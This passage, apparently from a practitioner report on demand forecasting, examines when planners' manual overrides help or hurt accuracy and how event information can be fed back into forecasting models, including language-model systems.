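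Participants who saw the 98.5% target made forecasts that were too high in every case, even for a product that would spoil in a day. This fits the idea that they were trying to avoid shortages. But an 85% target also calls for more stock than median demand, and it didn't generally raise forecasts. Fahimnia and colleagues suggest that participants trusted retailers with high targets to run successful promotions and doubted those with low targets. Some of the bias may therefore have come from beliefs about the retailer rather than a wish to avoid shortages.

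Forecasters with one to five years in the industry were more biased than those with none. A company could keep the target off the forecasting screen and apply it when calculating the order. This might reduce the bias, since the groups that saw no target made forecasts for ordinary weeks that were, on average, within 1% of the benchmark.

Records of past overrides give strong evidence that upward changes to demand forecasts are often mistaken, but nobody seems to have tested whether extra scrutiny of these changes helps. Focusing on upward changes also wouldn't suit every company. At the car-parts retailer described in FM magazine, the reductions for independent shops needed checking instead.

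Planners can check an increase to a forecast by asking whether they would still make it if a surplus cost as much as a shortage. If not, the increase is a safety margin.

### Minimum sizes and approval limits

A minimum size for overrides looks sensible because Fildes and colleagues found that small changes reduced accuracy in several companies. It would also save time. At five minutes each, the British retailer's adjustments would take about 50 hours per store each month.

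But Goodwin and colleagues also tested a ban on small changes in their 2011 experiment, and it didn't improve accuracy. Some people responded by making overly large changes. The evidence that small changes are often useless is much stronger than the evidence for banning them.

A safer rule would let planners ignore small effects and would base the threshold for overriding on whether the change affects the decision. An extra ten cases, for example, may matter only if the order then needs another pallet. A fixed percentage threshold ignores this, and for a product that sells five units a week, a 20% change is one unit.

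Approval limits have even weaker support. The main argument for them is Fildes and Goodwin's suggestion that planners take more care when senior managers will notice a failure. But Zalando's pricing managers approved overrides in bulk, so an approval step doesn't guarantee that anyone examines the evidence.

A company could let planners override a forecast without approval when the money at risk is below a set limit. Suppose the forecast is 1,000 cases and a planner wants to send 300 more for a concert. If the concert is cancelled, the extra cases cost at most €300, so a planner with a €500 limit can send them without asking. If the planner sends only 1,000 cases and demand reaches 1,300, the shortage costs €900. A late approval can therefore cost more than a mistaken override.

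The company should decide in advance what happens if nobody answers a planner's request to override the forecast before the order closes. The planner's figure could be used if the change reflects a documented event and is within an agreed limit. A second manager should be on call for changes large enough to fill the warehouse.

### Correcting a habit automatically

If a planner regularly exaggerates, software can shrink the planner's changes before using them. For past overrides, let *h* be the change the planner made and *d* the change the baseline forecast needed. The multiplier that would have minimised the squared error is

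sum of (*h* × *d*) ÷ sum of *h*²

Suppose a planner raised three forecasts by 100, 200 and 300 cases, when the right increases were 40, 150 and 240. The multiplier is 106,000 ÷ 140,000, or about 0.76. It would cut the concert override from 210 cases to 159.

Three cases are far too few to justify such a correction, which could make a good override worse. The planner may have made the earlier changes out of optimism about promotions, whereas the organiser has confirmed the concert in writing. The data team should therefore estimate the multiplier from many similar overrides and test it on later ones.

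The potential gain from statistically correcting overrides depends on how biased the planners are. Fildes and colleagues built corrections for the biases they had found in company overrides. But the car-parts merchants who changed forecasts were already adjusting by about the right amount, so a correction would have gained them very little. These corrections have good support in theory and in past data, but less from live use.

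Planners may also adapt by exaggerating their changes. If a planner knows that the software multiplies every change by 0.76, they can enter a change of 276 to get 210. Showing the planner the pattern and keeping the original number in the record makes this less tempting, and the company can still see whether the planner improves.

### What planning software does with overrides

Current planning software supports many of these steps. Its documentation is evidence of what the functions do, but not of whether they improve forecasts.

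According to SAS's *Working with Overrides*, a help page updated in March 2026, an override stays pending until the planner submits it, and then determines the final forecast for that period. If the company later selects a different forecasting model, the software prompts users to refresh the data and resubmit overrides already in use. This is a good time to check whether the new model accounts for the event behind an override, because resubmitting the override without checking could count the event twice.

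Retailers that use Oracle's software can approve forecasts manually, automatically or by exception, according to Oracle's *Forecast Approval Exceptions*. With approval by exception, the software checks each forecast against rules that the retailer can adjust, and sends unusual forecasts for review. It sorts these into four groups, from urgent to informational. The rules can flag a forecast that differs sharply from recent sales, last year's sales or the forecast approved the week before, or one that peaks higher than any past sales.

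All four rules are triggered by unusual numbers, so none would flag the concert Saturday. To catch it, a retailer would need an exception triggered by a calendar of local events.

For a one-off event, d2o's *Flagging one-off events* tells hotel staff who use the company's software to switch the date to manual and enter the number of rooms and the average rate they expect. The software passes these figures to its staffing tools. After the day ends, it determines whether to treat the result as an outlier, so that a one-off spike doesn't distort later forecasts.

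The help page warns that the override "does not teach the model a new pattern". If a concert takes place every summer, hotel staff may have to enter it again each year unless somebody tells the people who maintain the model.

### Practice on past events

Planners need practice at estimating the effects of events, but events are rare and their outcomes are noisy. Replaying past events, as in a parallel run, gives planners more cases. A training set might mix 20 events with 20 ordinary days, and the planner would see the actual outcome after each decision.

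Training cases should include ordinary days, because leaving a forecast alone is part of the skill. They should also include events that had no effect. Otherwise, planners will learn to change the forecast for every event.

Feedback has to distinguish good decisions from lucky ones. One useful check is whether events that planners gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. This check requires many events, because with only 20, a planner whose probabilities are right could plausibly see anywhere from 10 to 17 of them happen.

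Sroginis gave her participants feedback on two practice products, citing 2017 research by Petropoulos and colleagues in which feedback improved accuracy. That research covered forecasts made from past sales patterns, not events left out of the model. Sroginis gave the feedback to everyone, so her experiment can't show whether it helped. Two rounds of feedback did not stop participants from changing forecasts that already included the promotion.

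Planners also need to learn what information the model uses. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found experimentally that showing people an algorithm's inputs reduced their errors. But since Sroginis's participants ignored a plain statement about their model, a lecture is unlikely to be enough. Planners could practise sorting events into those the model covers, partly covers or leaves out. For the warehouse, the model covers a bank holiday, partly covers a promotion much larger than any before it, and leaves out a first concert.

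Drills like the invented road closure in a parallel run can also serve as training, especially if the news arrives 20 minutes before the order deadline and the usual approver is away. They are sensible preparation, but there seems to be no trial showing that they improve overrides.

Much other training advice is expert opinion too. Manning's *Judgmental forecasting*, a chapter in a book for practitioners, recommends using judgment when people have information the model lacks, and treats tracking forecast value added as essential. It also points out that the measure alone doesn't show planners how to improve. The advice fits the research, but the book doesn't test it.

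### What raised adherence at Zara

Changing what people see may influence them more than telling them to trust a model. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied how managers at the fashion retailer Zara responded to software that recommended clearance prices. A 2008 pilot had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, but managers often ignored the software when Zara introduced it more widely. In the winter 2010 sale, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61% of recommendations, and those of franchise countries followed 46%.

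Managers still cut prices when stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale, as they had previously. The software was designed to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. In countries with company-owned stores, each extra week the stock would last raised the probability of a deviation by 2.3%. Each additional price to set raised it by 6.8%, probably because managers were trying to simplify their work.

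In summer 2011, Zara began showing managers their revenue relative to the full-price value of their initial stock. This had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the recommendations. A year later, Zara added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points among franchise managers relative to managers of company-owned stores.

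Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the comparison helped because the revenue figure meant little without a reference point. That is plausible, but Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so the study isn't a randomised trial. Franchise managers who had followed the fewest recommendations raised their adherence by 15 points, while those who had followed the most lowered theirs by 5. Some movement like this would occur anyway, because people with unusually high or low figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

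Higher adherence was probably good for Zara, since managers were deviating largely out of old habit. Higher adherence would be a poor target for planners who often know about events that the model leaves out. A company could instead show those planners the forecast value added by their overrides for local events, beside last year's figure. The Zara study also recommends educating managers to trust algorithms, but this is the researchers' opinion, since neither change at Zara was a training programme.

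### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules on training and on human oversight, but the two sets of rules apply to different systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. A grocer that uses AI to forecast demand, for example, must consider what its employees know and how they will use the system, but it doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy.

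The oversight duty is more demanding and covers only high-risk systems. Article 26 in the European Union's *AI Act Documents* requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A planner who needs permission to change a forecast but never receives it would probably lack the necessary authority.

This duty doesn't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

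Most demand planning falls outside the high-risk class. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include safety components in critical infrastructure and tools for managing workers, but not forecasts of grocery sales. Since the July amendment, AI used only for purposes such as optimising performance or improving service efficiency doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Electricity and transport operators therefore have to examine whether a wrong forecast could cause such danger.

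Staff rosters are the most likely exception in ordinary business planning. In a discussion of draft guidelines from May 2026, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the Commission presumes shift-scheduling algorithms to be high-risk. A forecast of 400 customers on Saturday doesn't schedule anyone, but software that uses it to decide which employees work that day may well be high-risk. A company that buys both functions in one package should therefore assess them separately.

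## Getting event information back to the data team

The model will miss the next concert too unless somebody tells the data team what happened at this one. On the Monday after the concert, the planner or an analyst compares the model's and the planner's forecasts with the 1,240 cases the shops sold and estimates how much of the difference came from the concert. They record the estimate in an event register, a dated list that gives each event's place, expected effect and observed effect. The data team uses the register to decide whether to change the model, then tells the planner what it decided.

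The register should also include events that planners knew about but didn't act on, and events that had no effect. A list of only successful overrides would overstate the average effect of an event.

### How much the concert added

The simplest estimate compares sales with the baseline forecast:

1,240 ÷ 1,000 − 1 = 24%

Some of that difference probably had nothing to do with the concert, because demand on ordinary Saturdays differs from the forecast too. Suppose similar events raise demand by 15% on average, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points. Ordinary forecast errors add noise to each observation, also with a standard deviation of 10 points. The weight on the new observation is then

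10² ÷ (10² + 10²) = ½

and the forecast for the next concert at this site should be

15% + ½ × (24% − 15%) = 19.5%

If the model forecasts 1,000 cases for that Saturday, the company should expect 1,195 if the concert goes ahead. Uncertainty about the site's true effect and random variation on the day have a combined standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so demand should fall between about 1,070 and 1,320 cases two times in three.

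A noisier observation should get less weight. If the noise had a standard deviation of 20 points, as it might at a single small shop, the weight would fall to one-fifth and the estimate to 16.8%. The weight increases as observations accumulate. If a second concert raises demand by 20%, the average for the two concerts is 22%, its weight rises to two-thirds, and the estimate becomes 19.7%.

The register should record the size of the effect separately from the chance that the event happens. If the next concert also has a 70% chance of going ahead, the mean forecast is 1,000 × (1 + 0.7 × 0.195), or about 1,137 cases.

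The estimate also depends on the baseline. In the parallel run, the AI model forecast 1,040 cases for the same Saturday, and against that forecast the concert added only 19%. If shops in towns without a concert also sold 4% more than forecast, warm weather may explain part of the increase.

The planner had assumed that 6,000 ticket holders would add 300 cases, or 50 per thousand tickets. The observed figure was 40. Recording the number of tickets lets the next planner adjust for a bigger or smaller concert.

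### Four responses to an event

The data team can add a recurring event to the model as an input, mark a one-off so that it doesn't distort the sales history, obtain a new source of data, or leave the event to people. A register might contain an example of each:

| Event | Expected effect | Observed effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town carnival, every July | +12% | +14% | Add the carnival as an input |
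| Burst water main closes two shops | None expected | −18% | Mark the day as a one-off |
| Open-air concert, first at the site | +30% | +24% | Obtain the council's list of event permits |
| Rumour that a nearby factory will send workers home | −10% | −2% | Leave it to planners |

To choose between them, the team can first ask whether the event is likely to happen again. Sroginis suggests that planning software should prompt planners to say whether they expect an event to affect their forecasts only once. The software could then recommend an ordinary override for a one-off event and a model variable for a recurring one.

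A one-off event needs to be marked because it can otherwise affect forecasts for weeks. Suppose the model averages past Saturdays and gives the latest one a weight of 20%. If an event pushes one Saturday's sales 240 cases above normal, the next Saturday's forecast will be 48 cases too high, the one after that 38 too high, and so on until the excess adds up to about 240. The data team can prevent this by replacing that day's sales with an estimate of normal demand in the training data. It should keep the original sales figure on record.

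If the event will recur, the team should check whether its dates reach the company before the forecast deadline. Dates that are already in a company system can go into the model once there are enough past cases to estimate the event's effect. Until then, planners can use the register's estimate. If another organisation holds the dates, the company has to decide whether they are worth getting. If nobody records the dates, planners continue to adjust the forecast for the event themselves.

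Suppose planners already notice eight of the ten concerts near a warehouse each year. Missing a concert like the first one raises the expected cost by €540, so a list of permits that showed the other two would save €1,080 a year. A data connection that costs €5,000 a year would be worth it only if it served at least five similar warehouses.

Overrides that planners make every week usually point to a cause worth fixing, as with the routine additions to California's load forecast.

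### How the feedback goes wrong

The most serious mistake is to train the model on what planners decided instead of what customers wanted. Suppose true demand during a promotion is 1,000 cases, planners always add 10%, and the database records what the warehouse sent. The model learns to forecast 1,100 for the next promotion, planners raise that to 1,210, and the plan for the promotion after that is 1,331, even though demand is still 1,000. The same thing can happen if the data team fills gaps in the sales data with forecasts that planners have adjusted.

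To avoid this, the company should store the baseline forecast, the planner's forecast, the quantity sent and actual demand separately, and train the model to predict only demand. Planners' judgments can still be inputs to the model, because training will show how much they help predict demand. The British retailer in Sroginis's thesis didn't save its baseline forecasts separately, so she had to build simple models to judge the planners' changes.

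The register can also understate an event's effect when shops run out of stock. If the warehouse had sent only 1,000 cases for the concert and every shop had sold out, the register would show an effect of zero. The estimate for the next concert would then be 7.5% instead of 19.5%, making another shortage more likely. When shops sell out, the register should record the effect as "at least" the observed figure until someone estimates the unmet demand.

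Vague reason codes hide effects by mixing different events. If "local event" covers both a concert that adds 24% and a road closure that removes 20%, the average effect is only 2%.

There may be too few events to learn from, even if they are recorded well. With noise of 10 points per event, it takes about 15 concerts to estimate their average effect to within 5 points either way. Pooling data from similar sites helps if concerts have roughly the same effect at each.

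Finally, planners need to hear what the data team has done. If the team adds concerts to the model without telling anyone, the next baseline forecast will be 1,195. A planner who adds the usual 210 will count the concert twice and forecast 1,405. A short message would prevent this: "The concert added 24%. The model now includes concerts at this site, so please override only if you know something unusual about the next one." Planners who hear nothing back also have little reason to keep filling in the form carefully.

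### Letting planners mark events in the model

Planners can also mark events in the forecasting model themselves. They supply the dates, and the model estimates the effect from past sales. This suits recurring events because one mark can cover many products and shops.

The British retailer's planners marked too many events. They could add markers such as "Back to college" across all stores, and over 24 weeks, 92% of the roughly 197,000 combinations of product and store had at least one. Some products had about 30 different markers in 111 weeks of sales data. Almost half of the markers applied to products with no more than three weeks of sales history, which is too little for any model to estimate an effect.

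Sroginis tested the rest with a simple forecasting model. On average, only 11% of a product's markers had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level. About 5% of markers with no real effect would pass that test by chance, so nearly half of the significant results may have been luck. Yet almost every event mattered for some products.

In weeks when planners had marked an event but made no other change, adding every marker to Sroginis's model did not change its average error. Keeping only the significant markers reduced the error by about 10%. This figure probably overstates the benefit, because she chose the markers using all 111 weeks, including the 24 on which she measured accuracy.

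More than 40% of manual adjustments fell in weeks that planners had also marked as events. Where a marker coincided with an adjustment across all stores, the company's forecast error was more than four times that of the simple model. With a marker alone, it was about three times the simple model's error. The two systems used different forecasting methods, so the difference can't all be attributed to the markers and adjustments. But a company that lets planners both mark events and adjust forecasts should show them the event effect already in the forecast before they adjust it.

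### Asking planners for less

Methods that learn from planners differ mainly in how much they ask the planner to estimate.

| What the planner supplies | Example for the concert | Who estimates the size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| A whole forecast | 1,300 cases | The planner |
| The adjustment for private information | +300 cases | The planner |
| The event's strength | "Strong" | The planner and the algorithm |
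| The event's date | Saturday | The algorithm |

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking only for the adjustment. This also makes feedback easier, because the data team can compare the planner's 300 extra cases directly with the 240 that followed. A whole forecast of 1,300 might also include the planner's disagreement with the model about an ordinary Saturday.

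Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, propose asking planners for even less. In their method, Human-Guided Learning, the planner flags a special event and the algorithm estimates its effect. With repeated use, the algorithm learns how to weight the human input and the model's prediction. They tested the method in a laboratory experiment and a field study. The field data included more than three million records from a partner firm, according to the University of Arkansas' *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting*.

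Human-Guided Learning was more accurate than four established methods: adjusting the forecast by hand, statistically correcting people's judgments, averaging human and model forecasts, and using human judgment as a model input. It performed about as well as Integrative Judgment Learning, in which the planner also estimates the event's strength, and sometimes better. This is good evidence that planners can be useful without estimating the size of an event's effect.

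Still, an algorithm can't estimate the effect of the first concert from its date alone. The planner has to estimate the effect of a new kind of event, at least until the register contains a few comparable cases. A company could therefore ask for an estimate the first few times and only for a date after that. Nobody seems to have tested when to switch.

The retailer's experience also suggests that flags need some control. Marking a date takes so little effort that planners may flag every product in a category. The data team should check which flags improve forecasts on later data and remove the rest.

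### What language models have changed

Language models may let companies use event information that planners would otherwise have to enter themselves. In an early comparison, *Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2023), 123 people and five language models forecast retail sales with and without promotions. ChatGPT-4 and Bing were about as accurate as the people, while ChatGPT-3.5, Bard and Llama 2 were less accurate. Both people and models made larger errors during promotions. Starting from a better statistical forecast didn't consistently help either group.

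Newer models are more useful, although the best recent evidence is about choosing order quantities rather than forecasting sales. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* tested models on 1,320 stock-ordering problems and scored them on profit. A standard ordering formula scored 0.445. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494 on its own and 0.538 when it could review and change the formula's recommendation. It detected shifts in demand and used general knowledge, such as when people buy swimwear. But language models sometimes treated random variation as a real shift, and they had trouble tracking goods that had been ordered but had not yet arrived.

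People could still improve on the model's advice. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants each played three ordering games based on real sales data.

| Who decided | Profit score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Person advised by that language model | 0.534 |
| Language model with a person's occasional guidance | 0.464 |

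Participants did best when they read the model's reasoning and set every order themselves. They did no better when they gave the model general guidance every four periods than when they left it alone. General feedback from planners, such as "expect a busy summer", may therefore be much less useful to a model than a correction to one order.

Depending on the game, at least 30–60% of participants did better with the model than they or the model would have done alone. In 2023 the strongest models roughly matched people, whereas in this experiment people and models together beat either alone. Learning was easier in the game than in a shop, because participants could see true demand even when they ran out of stock.

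### Turning business notes into a model input

Companies can gain from event information they already have. ByteDance's EventCast system, for example, turns notes about campaigns and holidays into a model input. Its language model answers a fixed set of questions about each date, such as whether shipping is free and which day of a holiday it is. It can also draw on general knowledge, such as that shopping tends to rise during Ramadan and fall at Eid, when families stay at home.

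Hu and colleagues tested the system on more than 90,000 daily records from 160 regions in four countries, covering January to August 2025. The system forecast demand one to four days ahead. The table compares its average error with that of ChronosX, the best-performing alternative overall.

| Period | EventCast | ChronosX | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 0.885 | 0.948 | 7% |
| Event periods | 0.619 | 1.123 | 45% |

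The system's best result, a 57% reduction, came from one of the four countries. Over all days, the improvement was small and ChronosX was sometimes better, so a company whose demand rarely depends on events might benefit little.

During event periods, EventCast's error was 57% lower one day ahead and 83% lower four days ahead with event information than without it. The rival models received the same event summaries, but two of them were less accurate one day ahead with them than without. Giving the data team an event calendar therefore isn't enough if the model can't use it well.

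The company retrains EventCast every week on the latest 13 months of data. Warehouse managers receive a four-day forecast each morning and use it to plan staffing. Hu and colleagues measured forecast error, so the effect on staffing costs is still unknown. The system relies on what business teams have entered in the database, which will usually include a campaign but probably not a concert next to one warehouse.

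### Agents that learn from past revisions

Trip.com's forecasting agent edits a copy of a baseline forecast. Once sales are known, it compares them with both the baseline and its own revision, then stores a short lesson for later use. The forecasting model doesn't need retraining.

Liao and colleagues tested this memory over three ordinary weeks in January 2026. The agent had no stored lessons in the first week, so only the other two can be compared. In the second week, its average percentage error was 13.2% with memory and 12.4% without. In the third, it was 5.2% with memory and 8.0% without. By then, the memory contained evidence that the baseline had been too low two weeks in a row. Correcting for this is useful, but the error was lower with memory in only one of the two weeks, which is very weak evidence, and neither week contained an event.

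The agent forecast events more accurately when it could look up the previous year. In a 126-day forecast with four public holidays, it had the smallest error on every holiday. Most days weren't holidays, so its average error in tickets over the whole period was about the same as that of Prophet, the standard statistical tool.

The agent's instructions give what a user says less weight than any other kind of evidence. A revision based only on a user's instruction gets a confidence of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for one based on a single strong piece of evidence, such as sales during the same holiday last year. This keeps a marketing manager's optimism from distorting the forecast. But the planner's account may be the only evidence for a first concert, so a company that copied this ranking would need a way to give more weight to written confirmation from an organiser.

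### When an error has several possible causes

A forecast error doesn't show which event the forecaster misjudged. *JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) gives the example of higher-than-forecast demand during a promotion on a rainy day. The forecaster may have underestimated the promotion's effect or overestimated the rain's, or the rain may have changed how customers responded to the promotion. If the register attributes the whole error to the promotion, the register will be a poor guide to the next promotion on a dry day.

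Their system, JudgeCast, deals with this in several steps:

1. A forecasting model produces a baseline from past values alone.
2. A language model rates the effect of each outside factor, such as rain or a promotion, from strongly downward to strongly upward.
3. The language model uses these ratings to set a numerical adjustment.
4. Once the outcome is known, it produces four alternative sets of ratings that might explain the baseline's error.
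5. It works out an adjustment from the original ratings and from each alternative, and keeps the set that comes closest to correcting the error. It stores nothing if even the best adjustment is no better than leaving the baseline alone.

Kwon and colleagues tested the system on five datasets of electricity prices, one of electricity demand and one of daily shop sales. Its mean squared error was on average 16.7% lower than that of the best competing method on each dataset.

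JudgeCast's accuracy depended heavily on how it stored past decisions. On the shop sales, compared with having no memory, remembering only the original decisions that had improved the forecast raised the squared error by 59%, while the full method lowered it by 29%. A planner's override can likewise help for the wrong reason, so a register of successful overrides may mislead whoever uses it next. JudgeCast doesn't establish the true cause either. It finds an explanation that would have led to a good adjustment, which Kwon and colleagues say may not be the right one.

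This effort is often unnecessary when the data are reliable. For German electricity prices, JudgeCast's squared error was 159. Feeding the same outside factors directly into the forecasting model cut it to 73. When Kwon and colleagues shifted one of the factors by 12 hours, the direct method's error rose to 196 and JudgeCast's to 186. Nordic prices followed the same pattern. On three other tasks, direct input made the forecast worse, while JudgeCast improved it slightly. A data team should therefore try direct input first and keep the more elaborate method for data that are unreliable or that the model can't use well.

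### Checking a forecast for a missing event

A language model can also review forecasts without changing them. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a system developed at Amazon that judges whether a forecast is reasonable from a chart showing it alongside past sales. They tested five language models on 500 charts, half of which contained a deliberate fault such as a false spike or the wrong trend. The best model scored 0.88 and one human expert scored 0.97 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

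In a second test, Bhan and colleagues gave the models the dates of past and future promotions, and the best score was 0.84. All the models did worst when earlier promotions had raised sales but the forecast showed no increase for the next one. Planners most need help with this fault because the forecast looks normal, as it did for the concert Saturday.

The models also reviewed 1,000 real product forecasts without any information about events. One model flagged only 2% of them and another nearly 40%, so a company would need to choose a model whose flags its planners have time to check. The median error of the flagged forecasts was 17–74% higher than that of the rest, depending on the model, so the flags helped find poor forecasts. But all the models also approved some very inaccurate ones. Newer models weren't always better at this task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet outperformed the later Claude Opus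 4, so a company would need to test again each time it changed models.

### Events that only people know about

In all of these forecasting tests, the language models received their event information from a database, a calendar or the researchers. No test measured what happens when the only source is a planner who heard something that morning. The results show that software can take over much of the work of using recorded events, but not how many important events go unrecorded.

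Besides unrecorded events, people may know about events recorded where the company can't look, such as a rival's plans or the supplier news that may have helped the car-parts buyers. Other events are recorded too late to inform an order. If orders close at 11:00 and the council publishes a road closure at noon, a planner who heard about it at 10:00 has private information for the 11:00 order but not for the next one.

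People may also notice things in a model's data that the model missed, such as the lost orders in the stock-ordering game. A better model could learn to detect these, so they are a weaker reason to rely on people than information from a conversation the model has no access to.

Once a planner types "bridge closed Thursday, confirmed by the council" into the override record, a language model can apply the closure to every affected route. The planner must first find out about the closure and judge the source. Companies can make recording it easier by accepting a short note or voice message and letting software fill in the rest of the form.

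A company can use its own register to estimate how much it depends on such knowledge. For each override that helped, the data team checks whether the event appeared in any company system or public source before the deadline. If 30 of last year's 40 helpful overrides concerned events listed on the council's website, a data connection to the site could have picked up most of them. If 30 relied on information from conversations, the company should be careful about cutting the jobs of the people who had those conversations.
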